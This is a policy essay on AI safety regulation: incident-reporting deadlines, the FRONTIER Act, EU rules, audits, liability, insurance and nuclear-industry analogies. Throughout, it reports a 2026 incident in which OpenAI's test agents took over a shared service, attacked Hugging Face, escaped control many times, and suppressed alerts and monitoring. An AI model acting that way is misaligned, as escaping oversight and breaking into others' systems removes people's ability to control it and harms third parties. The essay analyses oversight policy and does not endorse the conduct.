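According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois and New York allow 72 hours for reporting an incident, while California allows 15 days. The difference could have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI discovered on 5 July that its agents had taken over a shared service. A 72-hour deadline from that discovery would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

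However, the takeover probably wouldn't have counted as a reportable incident in either Illinois or California. Both laws cover loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. They cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring only if this demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which a company's lawyers could dispute for much longer than 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control, which is much better for learning from near misses.

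The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced just after the breach, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems, but it would not have covered most of the breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face agents were taking a test, and most ran on an unreleased model.

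### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The requirement for outside evaluation is in a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. A signatory may skip outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while so few people do this work, but it gives companies little reason to help train more. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

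The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If either finds a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce it or withdraw the model. It has been able to impose fines since August 2026. For a company with Larkfield's revenue of $2 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

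### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. According to the National Law Review, each company is to have controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of directors who make sure the company fixes any problems.

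The accord doesn't define who counts as independent or what an auditor must test, and the companies don't have to publish the results. No agency supervises the accord. Its text suggests that lawmakers might eventually turn these steps into law.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require two kinds of review. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether the developer follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer would also hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether its framework, management and safeguards are good enough. The verifier would review internal use as well as public release, and would have to disclose any limits on its access in its report.

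This second review is a big improvement on a compliance audit, because a company couldn't pass it with a weak framework. But the bill uses a company's size to decide whether it gets this review. Suppose Larkfield has earned $3.5 billion over the past three years and spent $4 billion on AI. It would need the annual audit but no verifier, even though its model Kestrel is in Class 4, the highest class.

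The verifier's standard is also questionable. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a developer expects its model to save 20,000 lives through new medicines, but the model also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million people. The model could pass because the expected number of deaths is only 10,000. Comparing averages is a poor way to judge tail risks, and the developer would have a strong incentive to be optimistic about the medicines.

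OpenAI supports part of the bill but has not endorsed all of it. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the requirement that an independent organisation judge whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough. It was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment.

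On 19 November one of the bill's two lead sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version. The original would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The revision would let stronger state laws stand and override only weaker ones, an approach known as floor pre-emption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. The other lead sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The full text of the revision was still unpublished at the end of November.

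LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress sits in January 2027. Another bill may still include its audit clause. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set its own federal minimum standards.

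Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a Utah legislator and a privacy campaigner at a panel in Washington on 1 December both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

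### Being audited and having to act

A developer can comply fully with an audit law without following the auditor's recommendations. Suppose Larkfield's Illinois auditor reports that engineers ran Heron on an unmonitored server, which Larkfield's framework forbids, and recommends that the framework also require Heron to be cut off from the internet. Larkfield would have to fix the server problem, because breaking its own framework violates the law, but it could publish the recommendation without adopting it.

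The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the developer to describe, within 14 days of a verifier's report, what it has done or intends to do about each recommended correction. The verifier would have seven days to say whether these steps are adequate, and the government would get this opinion within 30 days of the original report. Officials could order another assessment to check whether the developer had made the corrections. But the bill includes no general requirement to make them, and seems to let later regulations define when corrective action is compulsory.

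Under the bill, the government could step in directly only in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. A serious weakness that might cause a disaster in three years would probably not qualify. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves developers to decide whether to release dangerous models.

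The bill gives verifiers a good reason to report weaknesses they find. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy, which the developer had failed to carry out.

European law comes closest to closing the gap, because the Commission can order a developer to act and fine it for refusing. In the United States, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would close it for some risks before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models for 30 days, or 60 with an extension. They could generally deploy a model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed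 its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

The White House Accord commits directors to making sure that problems are fixed, which Illinois law does not. But Illinois can fine a company that skips its audit, while nobody can penalise a company for breaking the accord.

### Fukushima and the captured regulator

These powers are useful only if the official who holds them is willing to use them. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. The tsunami that reached the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was about 14 metres high and flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down, and around 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

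The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts had warned that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off that coast. The panel put the chance at about 20% in 30 years for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch. A 6% chance in 30 years is roughly 1 in 500 a year, about 20 times the probability of the flood that the most dangerous tailings dams must withstand.

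In 2008 TEPCO staff used the panel's work to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers doubted the method and asked a society of civil engineers to study it further, which would take years. They did not build new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so a strict inspector might later work for the people whose policy he had obstructed. An inquiry set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the industry had captured its regulators, who protected the companies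 they were meant to supervise. In the early 1990s, for example, another nuclear safety body decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all power, then asked the companies to write the justification.

A more independent regulator might not have saved the plant. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable, because a seawall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami. A dissenting judge argued that waterproofing the buildings could have prevented the accident. His argument seems stronger, because a regulator that took the estimate seriously would have had several years to require other protections as well as a wall.

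In September 2012 Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, run by five commissioners whose appointments parliament must approve. Staff may not return to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority can make existing reactors meet new standards, which its predecessor had no legal power to do. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because there might be an active fault under the reactor, Tsuruga 2. The new system has been slow and expensive. By the end of 2024 only 14 reactors were back in service, partly because of lawsuits and local opposition.

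### Who would oversee the AI reviewers

The FRONTIER Act would repeat part of Japan's old arrangement. An Under Secretary of Commerce, appointed by the Secretary, would license the verifiers. The Secretary would also decide on emergency orders and could overrule the Under Secretary, so a warning about a leading American company would end up with an official whose department promotes American business and exports. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office has a similar conflict of interest because it both enforces the rules and encourages the use of AI.

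The bill has safeguards that Japan lacked. Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so a company couldn't withhold an unfavorable estimate for three years. State attorneys general could request reports and sue over violations. The Government Accountability Office would tell Congress every year how independent the verifiers were. An independent commission whose members serve fixed terms would still be better, because they could suspend a model without risking their jobs.

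Illinois sends its reports to an emergency management agency and the attorney general. This avoids the conflict of interest that arises when an agency that promotes AI also reviews its risks, but neither office has a record of evaluating frontier models.

### Mandatory or voluntary review

Voluntary review leaves time to learn what a good assessment looks like, and it avoids the delays that compulsory approval could impose on useful models. An executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June rules out mandatory licensing and asks agencies to design a scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. Voluntary review can also start quickly. OpenAI announced its embedded assessments seven weeks after signing the White House Accord, whereas Illinois's first audits are more than a year away.

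Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic sponsor of the American AI Security Act, replies that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight. Outside testing organisations also lack the staff and security clearances to do the government's part. The OpenAI assessments support the case for legal duties too, because the company set the terms and then fell out with an assessor over access. Some politicians consider any review system too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

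Once pilots have shown how much access an assessor needs, leaving that access voluntary mainly benefits the companies that would refuse it.

### Federal or state rules

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors presented it as a single national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). A catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border, and a company can't easily train a different model for each state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that federal pre-emption would save the government about $600 billion by 2035, but *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

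Most of those bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The three frontier laws are nearly identical, and their main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the burden on small businesses is a weak argument against them. Illinois also offers a way to avoid duplication without pre-emption. A developer can satisfy the state by following a federal law that the state has recognised as at least equivalent. (Illinois has not been as generous to its own cities, which it bars from regulating frontier models.)

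States acted first because Congress did not. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), more than 200 state legislators from both parties wrote to Congress in June to oppose pre-emption. The draft they opposed would have frozen state rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on the December panel, called that period "a lifetime in AI". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that his own bill on safety plans and incident reports failed this year after the White House called it "unfixable".

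The July bill replaced the three-year freeze with narrower pre-emption that has no end date. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged the June draft harmful overall because of its effect on state laws. After the changes, he said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the bill still had flaws but was by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere.

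Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that pre-emption would begin at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. If the July version became law on 1 March 2027, federal audits would be due a year later, only two months after those in Illinois, so the delay would matter little there. It would matter more in California, where developers have had to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, because the federal version of that duty would also take a year to begin.

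A federal floor would avoid this loss, but someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. For example, a state might require a public inspector to visit once a year, while federal law requires a private verifier to report twice a year. Courts could take years to decide which is more protective unless Congress names an official to do it.

### Fixed or adaptable standards

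A fixed rule, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, is easy to enforce because anyone can see whether a company met it. Technical tests go out of date much faster. According to the National Law Review, a duty to have effective, independently tested controls should stay relevant longer than detailed instructions on how to build a model. Matt Schruers, who heads the computer industry association, says lawmakers must first define what an audit measures, and suggests borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. He is right that an auditor without a standard can only offer an opinion, but international standards often take years to agree on.

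It also matters who can change the standard. In Illinois, a developer can rewrite the framework that its auditor will use, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Verifiers would propose their own methods and could lose their licences if those methods became obsolete. The bill is less flexible about which companies it covers. Officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them, even if better algorithms made a small model as dangerous as today's largest.

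New standards also need to apply to systems already in use. Japan's old regulator could not make an existing plant prepare for higher tsunamis, even if it learned that they might occur. If an AI regulator adopts a new test for attacks on industrial equipment, Larkfield should have to run it on Heron, which its engineers use every day, and on the next model it trains.

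## Attaching costs to an adverse finding

An adverse finding is a reviewer's conclusion that a safety claim is unsupported or a risk is unacceptable. If Heron fails a new test, Larkfield, the fictional developer, will compare the cost of fixing the problem with the cost of carrying on. An adverse finding is likely to change what the company does only if ignoring it costs more than acting on it.

### From publication to a stop order

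Suppose auditors find that one of Larkfield's teams is running Heron on a server without monitors, and Larkfield does nothing. The table lists the possible responses, starting with the mildest.

| Response | Who imposes it | What it costs Larkfield | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Auditors or the review board | The trust of some customers, staff and investors | Few people may read the report |
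| Required written answer | The review board or a regulator | A named executive has to defend the refusal | A well-written refusal costs almost nothing |
| Conditions on use | The review board or a regulator | Use of the server until its monitors work | Somebody has to check that Larkfield complies |
| Loss of insurance | An insurer | Cover, and any contract that requires it | It has little effect if nobody requires cover |
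| Damages | A court | Compensation for victims | They come after the harm, and Larkfield can't pay more than it has |
| Stop order | A regulator or a court | All income from Heron | Officials may hesitate to use it |

Reviewers should usually start with a mild response and move to a harsher one if the company doesn't act. A regulator whose only power is to shut a company down will rarely use it over a single server, and the company knows this. But when a fault could kill many people before the next deadline, starting gently is a mistake. Heron is in Class 4, so the board should ban use of the server at once and ask for explanations afterwards.

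### Why the threat of damages is too weak

A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a good reason to prevent it. But the owners of the storage tank beside the town would spend too little on its safety, because they could lose no more than the company was worth. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell called this the judgement-proof problem. A company in this position also buys too little insurance, because part of the premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to the victims.

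A hypothetical AI firm is worth $1 trillion. That size is realistic, since CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that investors expect Anthropic to be worth more. Each year the firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion a year. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year would halve the chance.

The safeguard would save society $5 billion a year in expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But the firm can lose only the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. It would spend $2 billion to save $0.5 billion, and would need $4 trillion at stake to break even (0.0005 × $4 trillion = $2 billion).

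Insurance can add to what the firm has at stake. Suppose the firm had to buy a policy that paid victims $100 billion on top of everything the firm itself could pay. A fair premium would be about $100 million a year. If the firm adopted the safeguard, an insurer that understood it would halve the premium. The firm would then save $0.55 billion, still far less than the safeguard costs. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the policy covered $3 trillion.

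Penalties for near misses work much better, because the firm can afford to pay them. Suppose the firm has a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss each year, and 1 in 100 near misses turns into the catastrophe. If the safeguard works by halving the number of near misses, a $30 billion penalty for each one would save the firm another $1.5 billion a year, just enough to make the safeguard worth buying. A $100 billion penalty would equal the expected harm from a near miss and bring the firm's total savings to $5.5 billion a year. A $1 million fine, like those in the state laws, would add only $50,000 a year. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a similar approach for the courts, which would award extra damages when an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have been a huge one.

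A $100 billion penalty also gives a firm a strong reason to hide its near misses. Legislators could steeply reduce the penalty for firms that report promptly and keep the full amount for firms that conceal incidents. This would work best if outsiders had enough access to discover an incident that a firm had hidden.

The third option is a legal duty to put the safeguard in place before running the system, which a regulator could enforce by stopping the system until the firm complied. If the system earns $5 billion a month, a month's delay would cost the firm more than the safeguard. Shavell argued in 1984 that such rules work better than liability when a company can't pay for the harm it might cause, and that liability works better when companies know more about the risk than regulators do. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, which is a good reason to use both rules and liability, and to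 have auditors narrow the gap between what companies and regulators know.

All of these calculations assume that the firm cares only about money. Its executives presumably also want to avoid killing people, so they might buy the safeguard anyway. But they would have to justify to shareholders a purchase that loses $1.5 billion a year.

### How nuclear power shares the bill

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them and insurers would not cover the whole risk. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability.

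The system now has two layers. The owner of a large plant buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large power reactors in the country share the rest, up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Beyond that the companies owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to find more money. Reactor owners have never had to pay into the second layer. Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American power plant, cost the insurers about $71 million.

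*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the liability cap helps victims get compensation quickly but does nothing to limit the harm. Japan's government has put the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. The cap also makes the judgement-proof problem worse, because it excuses even a wealthy owner from paying for damage above the cap.

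In return, every owner has a financial interest in the safety of other companies' reactors. A utility with ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion for an accident at a plant it doesn't own.

### The operators' institute

In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company that runs a power reactor in the country is a member. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends about two weeks at each plant, watching the crews work. The team grades the plant from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. At an annual meeting, the chief executives see one another's grades. A bad grade also raises the premium a plant pays to the industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to plants and the cost of long shutdowns.

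This pressure was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The institute had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, dealt with the problems only after the nuclear regulator, the NRC, ordered the plant to close. The NRC issued the order in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company's directors that its management had failed, and within months the company's two top executives had left. The plant stayed closed for two years.

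American plants have become much more reliable since the institute began work. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. Plants produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, but not all of it, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, several poorly performing plants closed, and competitive electricity markets later made each lost day more expensive. The institute's reviews failed to prevent the damage that inspectors found at Davis-Besse in 2002.

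The public can't see the grades. A branch of the consumer group Public Citizen sued for reports that the institute had shared with the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret because the institute supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. This secrecy is tolerable because the NRC has its own inspectors at every plant and can close a plant without the institute's agreement. AI has no such regulator, so a similar institute formed by AI developers would need to publish its grades or at least give them to a public body.

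### Whether AI companies depend on one another's safety

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Utility executives believed that another meltdown anywhere in the country could turn the public against every reactor. The utilities also lost little by helping one another, because most had regional monopolies and did not compete for customers.

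AI companies have some of this shared exposure. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, even if its own models did no harm. One lawsuit already follows this pattern. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, begins with the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The plaintiffs ask a California court to restrain not only OpenAI but also Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

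Governments can punish a whole industry too. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the United States suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for more than four months, including drilling by companies with good records.

AI companies' shared exposure is real, but so far it is much weaker than the utilities' was. AI companies compete directly for customers, so one company's accident could send business to another. Investors also don't seem to fear a shared disaster much. Months after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's share offering had reportedly drawn orders for six times the shares available, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

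Legislators could strengthen it with a pool like the nuclear one. Suppose six developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and each owes $50 billion if one of the others causes it. Each would then face an expected bill of $250 million a year for its rivals' accidents. Halving the rivals' risk would save it $125 million a year, which would pay for a lot of peer review. The other five would pay only $250 billion of a $10 trillion disaster, or 2.5%, so the pool's main benefit would be to give rivals a reason to check one another. The rules would have to stop reviewers from passing on trade secrets or using their meetings to fix prices.

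### What insurers will cover

An insurer can turn an adverse finding into a higher premium or a refusal to renew. This works only if the insurer is willing to cover the risk, and many are moving towards excluding AI risks. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law. Few of these exclusions have reached actual policies so far, but some are broad enough to exclude losses with only an incidental connection to AI.

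Insurers have also begun to sell policies specifically for AI. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. That exclusion would rule out most frontier models, because even their developers can't fully explain them. A policy limited to the declared purpose would be of little use after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents went far beyond their task.

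AI developers have little insurance. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to cover its own losses. The $300 million is 0.003% of $10 trillion. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that individual insurers, and perhaps even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

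The market for AI insurance may grow as the market for cyber insurance did. Older policies didn't mention cyberattacks. Insurers then excluded them, and eventually sold separate cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to speed this up by ruling quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, and by requiring AI companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover for AI risks. They would also make audits a condition of some public contracts. A developer that received an adverse finding could then lose its insurance and, as a result, its government customers. That could be a strong incentive to fix ordinary faults, even though no policy could pay for a catastrophe.

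### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee is supposed to oversee the company, is also a defendant.

California claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack entirely foreseeable and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

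According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

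Officials had tried milder steps first. In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta then issued subpoenas for evidence. According to his complaint, OpenAI replied with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

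OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In a statement carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would keep working with the attorney general. Other developers' agents have also broken into outside systems, which is a reason to investigate those developers too, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI's own testing was careless. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

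The state wants OpenAI to return money it gained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once for both named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted every misleading statement instead, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of individual pieces of misleading marketing for surgical mesh.

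The request for a court order may matter more than the money. California's suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Florida sued earlier in 2026 for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, and highlighted a teenager's suicide and a mass shooting, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. California, by contrast, is suing over a near miss that killed nobody. If it wins, a court could order better safeguards before a catastrophe, which an award of damages can't require. But the case could take years, and OpenAI will have replaced the models involved long before it ends.

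### How a voluntary standard can become a legal duty

A published standard can have legal force even if no law requires companies to follow it. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for coal barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radio receivers and their crews had missed the weather warnings. Most tugs at the time had no radios either, but the court reasoned that a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. Kierans and colleagues conclude that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common. A voluntary guide such as the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards institute NIST, could therefore help a court decide what a careful developer would have done.

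Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tugboat decision, later put the test as a formula. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. By this test the trillion-dollar firm would be negligent, because its safeguard costs $2 billion and prevents $5 billion of expected harm. But winning the case would not help most of the victims, since the firm couldn't pay for more than a tenth of the damage.

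The effect is therefore strongest for smaller harms. If an auditor had recommended the safeguard in writing, a victim could show that the firm knew about it and refused to adopt it. This gives a developer a reason to act on findings, but it could also lead its lawyers to discourage frank audits. Kierans and colleagues argue that good records can protect a careful company, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said such records reduce legal risk and make insurance easier to get. Legislators could strengthen that incentive by giving some legal protection to companies that commission an audit and promptly fix any problems found.

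### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

A developer can also promise to pause its own development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

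Anthropic made the serious argument that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. For example, if a firm with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing catastrophe stopped, and a rival with a 1 in 500 chance took its customers and grew more dangerous as a result, the world could end up less safe.

The critics also have a good case. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that he understood the change, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never trigger an alarm. The new policy also lets Anthropic continue when rivals are close behind, which is when the pressure to skip safeguards is greatest, and Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is.

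Anthropic has since said it would welcome a slowdown if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as confirmation that it won't slow down alone. He notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could probably afford a short pause. Competition is the bigger obstacle. Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the filing describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier, and that Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei called for the industry to pace itself.

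Companies still sometimes hold back models voluntarily. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI did so in September after poor safety results. But OpenAI decided for itself that the results were bad enough, and it would have owed nothing if it had gone ahead.

A joint agreement could address both the competition and the lack of a penalty. Each developer could deposit $10 billion with an outside body and forfeit the money if it continued after independent reviewers told it to stop. Ignoring the reviewers would then cost the trillion-dollar firm five times as much as a year of the safeguard, and the firm would know that its rivals had the same amount at stake.
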